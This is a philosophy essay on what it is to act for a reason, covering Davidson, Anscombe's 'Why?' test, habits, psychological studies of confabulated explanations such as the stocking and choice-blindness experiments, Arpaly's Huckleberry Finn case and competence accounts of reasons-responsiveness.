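In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse argued that Davidson's account fails for a large class of ordinary actions. People kick tables in anger, jump for joy and tear their clothes in grief. A woman may gouge the eyes out of a photograph of someone she hates. Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* sets out Hursthouse's three conditions for calling an action arational: the agent does it intentionally, she does not do it for a reason, and she would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion. Hursthouse does not mean that these actions are irrational. The woman with the photograph need not believe that she is hurting anyone or achieving anything else. Hursthouse thinks the woman's hatred fully explains what she does.

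If she is right, Davidson cannot define intentional actions as those that people do for reasons. One way to defend him is to look for a hidden purpose. Perhaps a man kicks his car to release tension, or a father ruffles his daughter's hair to let her know he loves her. Sometimes this is true, but often the father ruffles her hair simply because he feels fond of her, and it is a mistake to explain his action by a purpose instead.

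The desire-and-belief model can also explain an action without citing a further purpose. The man wanted to kick the car, and he believed that swinging his leg would be a way of kicking it. Defenders of the model can always find a suitable desire and belief in this way, since every intentional action comes with a description of what the agent was trying to do. In *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Scarantino and Nielsen, who name Michael Smith and Peter Goldie as defenders of the model against Hursthouse, reply that such pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions.

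A desire and a belief might not be enough to explain why a man kicks his car in anger. A stuntman who kicks a car for a film also wants to kick it and believes that swinging his leg will do it, but he isn't kicking it out of anger. A defender of Davidson can answer that the desire and belief explain the kick in both cases, and that anger explains where the angry man's desire came from. The dispute is then about whether the desire and belief are necessary, with a separate desire having to come between the anger and the kick. If the only evidence for that desire is that the man kicked the car on purpose, the defender is assuming the theory in dispute.

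Scarantino and Nielsen think that emotions can motivate people without such a pair of desire and belief. On their account, some arational actions turn out to be means to an end, while others resemble what animals do when something thwarts their motivations or when two motivations conflict. For example, a man who longs to hit his boss but doesn't dare might kick the car instead, with no thought of what kicking it will achieve. He need not be a passive victim of his anger, and Carruthers argues the same about emotional action in general.

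Another proposal is that people who act from emotion have a special kind of reason, which we might call an expressive reason. Mourners have reason to acknowledge how serious their loss is, and they can do this by tearing their clothes even if it changes nothing. Their purpose is to do justice to the situation as they see it. Others can judge whether they succeed, since a response can be inadequate, like a shrug at a funeral, or excessive, like wailing over a broken cup. The proposal suits grief better than it suits the angry man. We can tell him that his kick was far out of proportion, but it is doubtful that he was trying to make it proportionate.

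### Habits and the glass of water

Habits raise a similar problem, often without any emotion involved. A woman who brushes her teeth before bed does not do it by accident. Causal theorists tend to infer that she must have an intention to brush them, even if she formed it without conscious thought. Critics object that this doesn't follow, because her habit is enough to explain why the brushing is no accident. They argue that the only reason to add an intention is the theory that every intentional action needs one.

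Slips make the added intention seem less plausible. Suppose a man sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and, out of habit, takes the turning for his office. If habits work through intentions, he intended to drive to his office while he still intended to drive to the supermarket. It seems simpler to say that he took the turning out of habit, without intending to drive to his office.

Davidson can partly avoid this objection, because he thinks that people do many things intentionally without first forming an intention to do them. His account of reasons requires only a desire and a belief. But the objection also applies to the desire and belief if a theorist ascribes them to the driver merely because he turned the wheel. Pineda-Oliva, who wants to distinguish habits from desires, suggests what other evidence we could look for. As a child he got into the habit of pacing up and down whenever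 he answered the phone. The pacing is always the same response to a particular stimulus. By contrast, he can show his desire to visit Canada in many different settings, and what he does about it depends on the circumstances.

If the woman who drank mid-sentence was acting on a desire of this kind, on Davidson's account she drank for a reason. Her thirst was the favourable attitude, and she formed the belief when she noticed the water. She did not need to deliberate or to think of her thirst as a reason. Nothing suggests that her thirst and belief caused her to drink in the wrong way, as in the climber's case, since she shaped her hand to the glass and stopped when she had had enough. But she may be someone who sips from any glass within reach while she talks, thirsty or not. In that case, she had a reason to drink, but Davidson would have to say that it was not why she drank.

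## The view that the agent must be able to say why, and the evidence that people make up answers

To find out whether the woman drank because she was thirsty, we would normally ask her. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) built a theory of action around such questions. She held that people do something intentionally when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for their reason. A doctor who asks why a patient's eyelid keeps twitching wants a cause, which the patient may not know. If he asks why she is rolling up her sleeve, he wants her reason and expects her to know it. But psychologists have found that people sometimes give sincere but wrong answers to such questions, which is awkward for a view that gives the agent's own answer so much weight.

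### Knowing without looking

Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, explain the test with a doorbell example from Anscombe. A visitor is leaning on the bell without realising it. When someone asks why she is ringing, she says she didn't know she was. With that answer she refuses the question, and her ringing is not intentional. It is still not intentional if she then looks round and sees her shoulder on the button, or works out that she must be the one ringing because nobody else is near the door. She now knows that she is ringing the bell, but only as a bystander could. To ring it intentionally, she would have to know this without observing herself or working it out.

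The doodler who says "for no particular reason", on the other hand, accepts the question and answers it. Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money is in your pocket, which doesn't show that the question was a mistake. But to have acted for a reason, the doodler would need a more informative answer, such as that she was trying out a pen.

Anscombe calls an agent's knowledge of what she is doing "practical knowledge". She explains it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter but he buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, whereas a detective who then writes "butter" has made a mistake in his record. Practical knowledge is like the shopping list, because the agent makes her behaviour fit it rather than learning it by observing her behaviour.

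William James's patient, who believes he has raised his arm when someone is holding it down, is a difficult case for this idea. He knows without looking what he is trying to do, but he is wrong about what is happening. Perhaps people know without observation only what they are trying to do. That would still distinguish the patient from the visitor at the door, who wasn't trying to ring anything.

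The test also works for Davidson's climber. As Kalis and Ometto point out, he discovers that he is letting go of the rope, much as someone watching him might. An Anscombean can therefore explain why his letting go wasn't intentional without defining the right way for a desire to cause a movement.

### Habits and onions

In their introduction to a journal issue on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) quote William James's estimate that at least 99% of what people do between getting up and going to bed is automatic and habitual. Even if that estimate is far too high, a theory that says people never act for reasons when they act from habit would imply that they seldom act for reasons during most of their day.

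Psychologists usually define a habit as a learned response that a familiar cue sets off directly and doesn't adjust to short-term changes in the person's goals. Kalis and Ometto imagine a woman who goes running every morning at nine. When the clock shows nine, she reaches for her shoes without thinking, and she may do so even the day after injuring her knee. If her reason has to be an earlier event that set off the reaching, such as weighing up whether to run, she seems to have had no reason, because she was responding directly to the clock.

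Some philosophers who think that reasons are causes, among them Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly, reply that the runner's reason can be an unconscious cause. Kalis and Ometto ask what justifies assuming that such unconscious states exist in exactly the cases where we would like to find a reason. They also object that causal theorists need to exclude cases like the climber's, and usually do so by requiring the agent to reason her way to the action or to endorse her reason. Railton says that both are missing when people act from habit. This second objection has less force against a theorist who requires only that the desire and belief keep guiding the movement, since a desire could do that without the runner being aware of it.

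Kalis and Ometto propose that the runner's reason was never an earlier event. In their example, a cook is grabbing an onion because she is cutting onions, cutting onions because she is making risotto, and making risotto because she is preparing Christmas dinner. Each explanation places what she is doing within something larger that she is also doing. She can reach for another onion for a reason without first thinking "I need another onion", as long as she knows, while she reaches, what the onion is for. She can know this without thinking about it, just as people know many facts they aren't thinking about at the time.

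On this account, practical reasoning is knowing how the steps of an action fit together. The agent has this knowledge throughout the action, so the reasoning doesn't have to happen beforehand. The cook's answers to "Why?" start with the onion and end with the dinner. If someone asked how she was preparing the dinner, she could give the same steps in the opposite order. Likewise, the runner reaches for her shoes for a reason if she knows that she is getting them in order to run.

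Kalis and Ometto think she still reaches for the shoes intentionally on the morning after the injury. When she remembers her knee, she is surprised to be doing this today, but not surprised to learn that she is reaching for her shoes. They are less sure about a group of Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. If the soldiers didn't know that they were marching in formation, they had no answer to the question of why they were doing it, and they weren't doing it for a reason. The man who sets out for the supermarket and takes the turning for his office may or may not be turning for a reason. If someone asked him at the junction why he was turning, he might say "to get to work" before he caught himself, or he might say that he hadn't noticed he was turning.

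This is more discriminating than a theory that accepts or rejects all habits together. It also makes sense of Ji and Wood's finding, discussed by Kalis and Ometto, that for people with strong habits, past behaviour is a better predictor of what they will do than their stated intentions. What matters for an Anscombean is whether they can say why they are doing something while they are doing it. But Kalis and Ometto argue only that if Anscombe is right about intentional action, people can act from habit for reasons. Someone who thinks that reasons have to be causes will want to know what the runner's knowledge does besides enabling her to answer questions.

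### Idle tongue movements

In *The Will* (1980), Brian O'Shaughnessy described behaviour that fails Anscombe's test but still seems to be something people do. For example, a man absorbed in a newspaper runs his tongue along the back of his teeth without being aware of it. Unlike a heartbeat or a twitch, this is a movement he makes himself, and he can stop as soon as he notices it. O'Shaughnessy called such movements sub-intentional acts. He thought that people perform them, but not intentionally or for any reason.

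If someone asked the reader why he was moving his tongue, he would say that he hadn't realised he was. He refuses the question just as the visitor at the door did, so he had no reason by Anscombe's test, and O'Shaughnessy agrees. So far the example is a problem only for someone who thinks everything people do is intentional. It also shows a practical difficulty with the test, which is that asking the question makes the reader aware of his tongue. If he carries on, he may now be moving it intentionally, although it is moving just as before.

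The example is harder if a piece of apple skin is stuck between the reader's teeth, and his tongue works at it until it comes loose and then stops. He is no more aware of this than he was of the idle movement, and he would give the same reply, but this movement has an obvious purpose. Anscombe's test still groups it with the idle movement, because the reader didn't know what he was doing, and the test depends on that knowledge rather than on how intelligent the behaviour is. Someone impressed by how well the movement suits its purpose will think the test has missed a reason. An Anscombean can answer, as Butterfill does about infants, that behaviour can have a purpose without the agent having a reason.

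It doesn't follow that creatures without language have no intentions. Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions, though they cannot express them. Speech adds a way for other people to find out what an agent intends.

### Stockings, detergents and faces

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that asking people why they acted is not a very reliable way to find out. In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson also found a position effect among 378 people who judged four different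 nightgowns.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cue raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When asked specifically whether the word pairs had influenced them, about a third said they probably had. But for some words, many more students reported an influence than the cue could have affected.

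People also reported influences that weren't there. While some students watched a documentary, a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by relying on general ideas about what usually causes such responses, not by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson reported that people who had only read descriptions of the experiments made much the same mistakes as the participants, so any special access the participants had to their own minds didn't help them.

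Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a cue might be only one of several causes of an answer, so a student who cited something else could have been right that it mattered more. They also accepted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their results concern groups, so the position effect shows that something other than quality influenced many of the 52 shoppers, but not which ones.

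Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect made-up reasons in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including cases where people said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed somewhat more often than those who had two or five seconds.

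Participants explained the choices they hadn't made about as readily as the ones they had. Raters who did not know which explanations were which found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some people praised features found only in the face they had rejected. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. So some people invented reasons on the spot, and others still remembered what had attracted them.

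Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out that people had noticed the switch but been afraid to mention it. Hall and colleagues (2010) later found the same effect with tastes and smells. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple with bitter grapefruit. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) write in *Choice blindness in financial decision making* that Johansson and Hall later reported that many people still miss such switches when researchers account for attention and engagement with the task.

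These results are strong evidence that the reason someone gives for a choice afterwards may not be why she made it. They are weaker evidence that she had no reason when she pointed, since the person who went on talking about a smile apparently had a reason.

### A shovel and a pair of slippers

In the studies so far, people explained choices they had made. Some patients also explain movements that the speaking part of their brain may have had no role in choosing. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw so that it reached only the left half, which controlled most of his speech, and a snowy scene so that it reached only the right half. They asked him to pick matching pictures from a set in front of him. With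 his right hand, which the left half controlled, he picked a chicken, and with his left hand he picked a shovel, which goes with snow. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Presumably the half of his brain that answered had not seen the snow, and learned about the shovel by seeing where his left hand was pointing. If so, he knew about that choice only by observation, and on Anscombe's view the question "Why?" didn't apply to it, at least when put to the part of him that could speak, but he answered anyway. The visitor at the door could tell that she had only just found out what she was doing, but P.S. gave no sign that he could tell this about himself.

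In *Physical Control of the Mind*, Delgado describes how his team used an electrode to stimulate a region deep in a patient's brain. The patient turned his head and slowly moved his body to one side, as if he were looking for something. The team did this six times over two days, with similar results. Each time, the patient took the movement to be his own and had a sensible explanation for it. He said "I am looking for my slippers", "I heard a noise", "I am restless" or "I was looking under the bed".

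The patient's movements were alike while his explanations varied, which fits the view that the electrode moved him and he made up the explanations. But Delgado admitted that he couldn't rule out that the stimulation had caused a hallucination and the patient moved in response to it. In that case "I heard a noise" may have been an honest and accurate explanation of why he looked round. "I am restless" might also have been true, if the current made him restless. The team could have learned more by putting his slippers where he could see them and watching whether he stopped.

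Another of Delgado's patients reacted differently. Stimulating the surface of his brain made his right hand close into a fist. He knew he hadn't closed it himself, and when he tried and failed to keep his fingers straight, he said, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will." He refused Anscombe's question, as she would expect. So people don't claim as their own every movement an experimenter causes. They seem most likely to claim one that looks like something they might have done on purpose.

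### What the answers were wrong about

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt that the evidence for unconscious influences is as good as many of their colleagues suppose. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), they argue that experimenters testing for awareness must ask about whatever actually influenced the choice, and they think the stocking study fails this requirement. The shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and been influenced by that order rather than by position. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that people might put off choosing until they had looked at everything. On this interpretation, a shopper who denied that position had influenced her was right. Newell and Shanks criticise other areas of decision research in similar ways. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence, but think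 that Newell and Shanks understate how much of it there is.

Even if the shoppers were right about position, we still have to explain what they said about quality, because the pairs were identical. Their answers may have been true but incomplete. Suppose the last pair felt softer to a shopper because she touched it last. The softness she thought she felt was then her motivating reason for choosing it, and the order in which she touched the pairs was an explanatory reason she didn't know about. Othello was also wrong about the facts and unaware of much that led to his belief, but nobody concludes that he had no reason. Something similar may be true of the word association study. Since 10 per cent of students gave the expected answer without a cue, about half of those who gave it after a cue would probably have done so anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation.

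In a related response to the stockings study, *Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, people who introspect can report how they are deciding, and it is no failure of introspection if they cannot report what caused them to decide that way.

This reply works only if the shopper had the impression of softness before she chose. If she felt no difference, picked the last pair and then thought of softness when the interviewer asked, softness wasn't her reason. The stocking study doesn't show which of these happened. In the photograph study, some people certainly thought of the reason afterwards, because they cited a feature that the face they had chosen didn't have.

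Kalis and Ometto defend Anscombe differently. They accept that the shoppers made something up, but argue that the shoppers knew what they were doing and for what purpose. The interviewers had asked them to pick the best pair, and they were picking a pair in order to say which was best. Similarly, ball players who run to make a catch often describe the ball's path incorrectly, but they know they are running to catch it. Practical knowledge covers how the steps of an action fit together, not the physics of the ball or the psychology that made one pair seem better than another.

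I think it is fair to call this a retreat as well as a defence.

When we ask people why they did something, we often want to know why they chose one option over another, and Kalis and Ometto concede that people can be wrong about this. Ashwin surely knows that he is buying lilies to cheer Sarah up. But he could be wrong about whether he is buying them because she loves lilies or because she enjoys getting flowers, which is the sort of mistake that Nisbett and Wilson's participants made.

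Kalis and Ometto go further, saying that Anscombe's view leaves no room for agents to be mistaken about how the steps of their actions fit together, because it defines action in terms of that knowledge. Delgado's patient, for example, said that he was looking for his slippers. If he was, he turned his head for a reason. If he wasn't, an Anscombean will say that he lacked practical knowledge and so wasn't acting intentionally under that description. Neither outcome would refute Anscombe, but we cannot tell which is correct from what the patient said. The view may be right about what acting for a reason is and still not give us a dependable way of recognising it. The same difficulty affects language models' accounts of themselves. Carruthers draws on false explanations in arguing that people do many things for no reason.

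Experiments about causes may still bear on Anscombe's view. In his dissertation, *Acting for a Reason: A Wittgensteinian Approach* (2018), Amos Browne argues that philosophers have misread Anscombe and Ludwig Wittgenstein in taking them to hold that a reason cannot be a cause. Browne imagines two people who reach a crossroads and turn left at a sign. One follows the sign without a thought. The other has never seen a signpost, notices a piece of wood with a tapered end, and finds that it makes him decide to turn left. Both could mention the sign if asked why they turned, but only the first was following it. Browne attributes the difference to her ability to follow signs and the practice in which she learned it, rather than to some further event in her mind. The sign could still have caused her to turn. Kalis and Ometto likewise say that an agent's understanding of what she is doing guides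 her movements as she acts. If so, evidence that her understanding had no influence on her movements would count against her having acted for the reason she gives.

### People who knew how they chose

More recent work suggests that people can know a good deal about how they decide. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers worked out from the choices which weights and shortcuts each person had actually used.

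The weights people reported correlated well with the weights their choices revealed, at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had looked at only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it fully correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied among participants from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics measured explained why.

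Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had relied on. They showed 421 observers the choices that another person had made and paid them for describing that person's weights and shortcuts accurately. The people who had made the choices did better, although they weren't paid for accuracy. Their average correlations were 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They seem to have known something about their choices that they couldn't have learned just by watching themselves. This would have surprised many experts. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, and the mean prediction was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

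These participants had advantages that the shoppers lacked. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they reported on a list of attributes that they had been comparing for 100 trials. The shoppers, by contrast, found it implausible that the position of a pair of stockings had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that their studies did not rule out accurate reports from people whom an experimenter had told to watch their own thinking. So the two sets of results are compatible, since people are often right about considerations they have attended to but often wrong about influences that never struck them as relevant. Undeliberated behaviour is difficult to assign to either category, because people act on something they have noticed, such as a glass of water, while attending to something else.

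### What the woman could say

If a friend had interrupted the woman mid-swallow to ask why she was lifting the glass, she could probably have said, without looking at her hand, that she was having a drink. The experiments give little reason to doubt this part of her answer. On Anscombe's view, she was then lifting the glass intentionally and for a reason, to drink, even though she hadn't thought about it beforehand. If she had looked down in surprise to find a glass at her lips, her drinking would be like the idle tongue movements, and she would have had no reason for it.

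Her answer to the further question of why she was drinking deserves less trust. Anyone would say "I was thirsty", and an observer who knew nothing about her would guess it. She might say it just as sincerely if she in fact sips from any glass within reach.

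## The view that responding to reasons is enough

We could also ask what the woman would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose she would have left the glass alone if it had been empty, or if she hadn't been thirsty. Then her reaching depended on the facts that made it sensible. Some philosophers think that people who respond to reasons in this way act for those reasons, even if they don't recognise them as reasons and couldn't say what they are.

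### Reasoning that nobody decides to do

According to Arpaly and Schroeder, the processes that let people act for reasons without deliberating are not voluntary either. Their juror can decide to go over the testimony again and write down what each witness said, but she can't decide what her notes will make her believe. When she sees that two witnesses put the defendant in different towns at nine o'clock, she concludes that one of them is wrong. She has a good reason for this belief and holds it for that reason, but she only chose to review the evidence, not to draw the conclusion.

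On this account, deliberation is a tool that helps with hard problems, but people use it through the same capacities they rely on when they aren't deliberating. Arpaly and Schroeder add that a person's attitudes must move her because they support what she does. This excludes Davidson's climber, who loosens his grip because a thought frightens him. An equally frightening thought that gave him no reason to let go could have had the same effect.

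Peter Railton gives a similar account of practised behaviour, which he calls fluent agency. For example, an experienced driver chatting to a passenger eases off when the car ahead brakes, leaves more room in the rain and moves over for a cyclist without breaking off the conversation. Railton argues that deliberation itself depends on this kind of fluency. To deliberate, people need relevant considerations to occur to them and a sense of when they have thought enough.

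Someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires recognising it as a reason can accept this description of the driver and still deny that she moves over for a reason. They could say that the juror at least sees the conflicting testimony as evidence. Arpaly therefore needs a case in which someone acts for a reason without regarding it as a reason for what he does.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone he grew up with, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways he can't do it, and he scolds himself for being weak.

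Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* (2002) that it matters why Huck couldn't turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks Huck was merely soft-hearted. In Arpaly's view, if Huck protected Jim through some primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he wasn't acting for reasons at all. But she prefers a reading in which Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever reflecting on it. He has spent a long time with Jim, who shares his language, knowledge and superstitions, and at one point he surprises himself by apologising to him. On this reading, Huck is reluctant to turn Jim in because he sees him as a person, so he acts for a good moral reason while believing that he is doing wrong.

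The two readings predict different behaviour. A boy who only hates to see a man in chains should find it easier to betray Jim by letter than in person. Later in the novel, Huck writes to Jim's owner, but then he thinks about his time with Jim and tears the letter up.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is as ignorant of his reason as Arpaly supposes. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". This Huck is confused, and half recognises that he has a moral reason to protect Jim. Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. Holton answers that readers admire Huck because of everything Twain wrote about him, so we can't change the character and assume they would feel the same. He also finds Arpaly's Huck hard to believe, because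 someone who had consistently treated Jim as an equal would surely notice and wonder why.

At the end of the book, Huck also goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous and unnecessary scheme for freeing Jim. Holton names Clarke (2020, *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*) among the writers who think much less of Huck because of these chapters. If Huck had been responding to the fact that Jim is a person, we would expect him to object to the scheme.

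Holton does defend Arpaly against one criticism. Zoë Johnson King argues that if people have no idea that they are doing a certain kind of thing, they do it only by accident. Holton's counterexample is steering a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist briefly turns the handlebars to the right, which makes the bicycle lean into the bend. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they have learned to do it reliably, so it is no accident. It is less clear that they do it for a reason, and Holton notes that Gilbert Ryle regarded such movements as reflexes.

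Huck is therefore a doubtful example of someone who acts for a reason without recognising it at all. The drinking case is easier in one respect, because the woman has no opposing belief about what she ought to do.

### Noticing a reason and acting on it

A person can fail to respond to a reason because she doesn't notice it or because it doesn't move her enough. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), use "receptivity" for the capacity to recognise reasons and "reactivity" for the capacity to turn them into choices and behaviour. Arpaly has examples of both failures. A mother who runs her grown-up son's life can't grasp that he might decide things for himself, however often people explain it to her. Mary knows that she promised to return a friend's book, but it is freezing outside and she stays at home. Arpaly admits that the two failures are hard to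 tell apart in practice, as when people wonder whether a spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't care about it.

Fischer and Ravizza argue that being responsible for an action requires moderate responsiveness to reasons, which demands more receptivity (recognising reasons) than reactivity (acting on them). A responsible person must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. For example, someone who sees a ticket price of £1,000 as a reason to stay at home should see £2,000 as one too. But that person need only react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza think that someone who can react to one such reason can react to any. They reject requiring people to respond to every sufficient reason, because that would excuse everyone who is weak-willed. They also reject requiring a response to only one reason,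 however bizarre, because someone badly out of touch with reality could then qualify as responsible.

That last claim is doubtful. Alfred Mele imagines a man with agoraphobia who would leave his house if it were on fire, but not to attend his daughter's wedding next door. His reaction to a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding.

These conditions apply to the mechanism that produced the behaviour, which may be habit on one occasion and deliberation on another. If the driver stops chatting to work out a confusing junction, her care there is little evidence of how well she responds to reasons when driving by habit.

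Moderate responsiveness is meant as a condition of responsibility, and people can be responsible for something they did not do for a reason. A driver who forgets to check his mirror may be to blame for the crash, because he could have noticed that he should look, but he had no reason for not looking. On the other hand, a four-year-old who hides a broken plate to avoid a scolding does it for a reason, though we don't hold him fully responsible. We decide whether the woman is responsible for drinking by asking whether she could have responded to a good reason not to drink, but to decide whether she drank for a reason, we have to ask what led her to drink.

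### Changing the facts about the glass

Suppose the glass is empty and the woman can see that it is. If she leaves it alone, the presence of a glass wasn't enough to make her reach. If she raises it to her lips anyway, she was probably acting on a habit that the glass triggered, and the water had little to do with it. This test works only if she can see inside, because picking up an empty mug might show only that she expected there to be water in it.

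Suppose a thirsty woman, in the middle of a conversation, drinks from a glass of water without knowing that it is salty. Errol Lord (2013) argues that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons one possesses, and that possessing a reason requires being in a position to know it. On this view, she makes no rational mistake by taking the first mouthful, because she can't know the water is salty until she tastes it. If she then puts the glass down, the taste made a difference to her, but disgust might have stopped her as automatically as a bright light makes people blink. There would be better evidence that she was responding to a reason if, ten minutes later, still thirsty and still talking, she reached past that glass for the jug.

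The third change is that the glass belongs to the man beside her. She is just as thirsty and the water is just as good, so the only new reason against drinking it is that it is his. If she leaves his glass alone and takes her own without a pause in the conversation, she seems to be responding to ownership without thinking about it, though she may only be used to reaching to her right. We could find out by swapping the glasses. If she then drinks his water, she may not have noticed whose it was, which would be a failure of receptivity, or she may have noticed and drunk it anyway, which would be a failure of reactivity.

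Finally, suppose that her doctor has forbidden her to drink before an operation. Nothing on the table reminds her, so she has to remember it. She might reach out, stop and think, "I'm not allowed". That would show only that she responds to the doctor's orders when she deliberates. If her hand never moved toward the glass, the prohibition might be influencing her even while she attends to the conversation. Or she might drink, and remember a moment later with dismay. She would have failed to respond to a strong reason against drinking, but people often act for one reason while overlooking a better one, so she could still have drunk because she was thirsty.

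None of these changes removes her thirst. Someone who sips from any glass within reach might still pass over an empty glass, reject salt water, leave other people's drinks alone and obey her doctor. To find out whether thirst made a difference, we would have to give the woman plenty to drink beforehand and see whether she still reached for the glass.

### Thermostats, grocers and a charity gala

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold, and would have left it off if the room had been warm. There is good reason to heat a cold room, but nobody thinks thermostats act for reasons. Butterfill writes that when agents behave intelligently but unreflectively, their apparent concern with rationality is "entirely nature's doing". A thermostat's apparent concern with rationality similarly comes from the engineer who designed it.

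An obvious reply is that people respond to far more than thermostats do. A simple thermostat will heat an empty house with the windows open, whereas the woman may take account of her thirst, the contents of the glass, whose it is and what her doctor said. But an engineer could add sensors for open windows and the price of gas, and it is hard to say how many sensors the thermostat would need before it had reasons. The same difficulty arises with AI systems. Arpaly could reply differently, because she thinks that people who act for moral reasons act out of concern, which she takes to be a kind of desire. Concern affects what people feel and notice as well as what they do. Someone who loves birds, for example, is more likely to spot one on a roof. A thermostat has no concern for anything. This reply is plausible, but it implies that responding to conditions is not enough unless the agent also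 cares about something.

Behaviour can also fit a reason by coincidence. Cunningham's *Moral Worth & Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* gives the example of Leo, who goes to a charity gala because he believes it will raise money for homeless people. In fact, the organisers plan to keep the money. Leo has also forgotten that he promised to meet a colleague there. His promise makes it right for him to go, but it isn't why he goes.

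Imagining different facts will usually expose a coincidence. Leo, for example, would have gone to the gala even if he had promised nothing. But this test doesn't always work. Kant's grocer charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. We can test his motives by imagining that cheating pays, but Arpaly points out that in another world an invisible hand might reliably make the pursuit of profit lead to right action. Even there, she thinks, the grocer's fairness would be accidental, because he is attracted to fair prices for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

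Suppose that a grocer cares about both fairness and profit, and that either would be enough to keep his prices fair. If we remove one motive, the other still produces the same prices, so changing one fact at a time could suggest that neither was his reason. The same problem affects the test of giving the woman plenty to drink beforehand. If she still sips, we learn that her habit can make her drink when she isn't thirsty, but not whether habit or thirst made her drink the first time.

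### Competence accounts

Susanne Mantel tries to close these gaps in her book *Determined by Reasons* (2018). On her account, people act for a normative reason when what they do manifests a competence, meaning a reliable ability to do what reasons of that kind favour. The idea resembles Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge, which he illustrates with an archer. If one gust of wind blows a good shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill.

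Mantel divides this competence into three. Clayton Littlejohn, in a review of *Determined by Reasons*, illustrates them with Agnes, who butters toast because she promised to make breakfast. She needs an epistemic competence to get facts such as her promise right, a volitional competence to be moved to do what such facts favour, and an executional competence to do what she is moved to do. In the drinking case, the woman would use them to see the water, be moved to drink it and guide the glass to her mouth. Littlejohn notes that Mantel allows people to respond to reasons without forming beliefs about what they ought to do, so the woman needn't have judged that she should drink.

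This account gives sensible answers about the earlier cases. The climber loosens his hold from nerves, without exercising any ability to do what he is motivated to do. Leo's ability to respond to promises plays no part in his going to the gala, because he has forgotten his promise. The grocer with two motives counts as setting his prices because they are fair if his pricing manifests a competence to respond to fairness. In *On The Intellectual Conditions for Responsibility*, Lord (2017) similarly appeals to knowing how to respond to reasons. He rejects theories that require people to use, or be able to use, concepts such as "reason" or "ought", because he thinks they make acting for the right reasons too intellectual.

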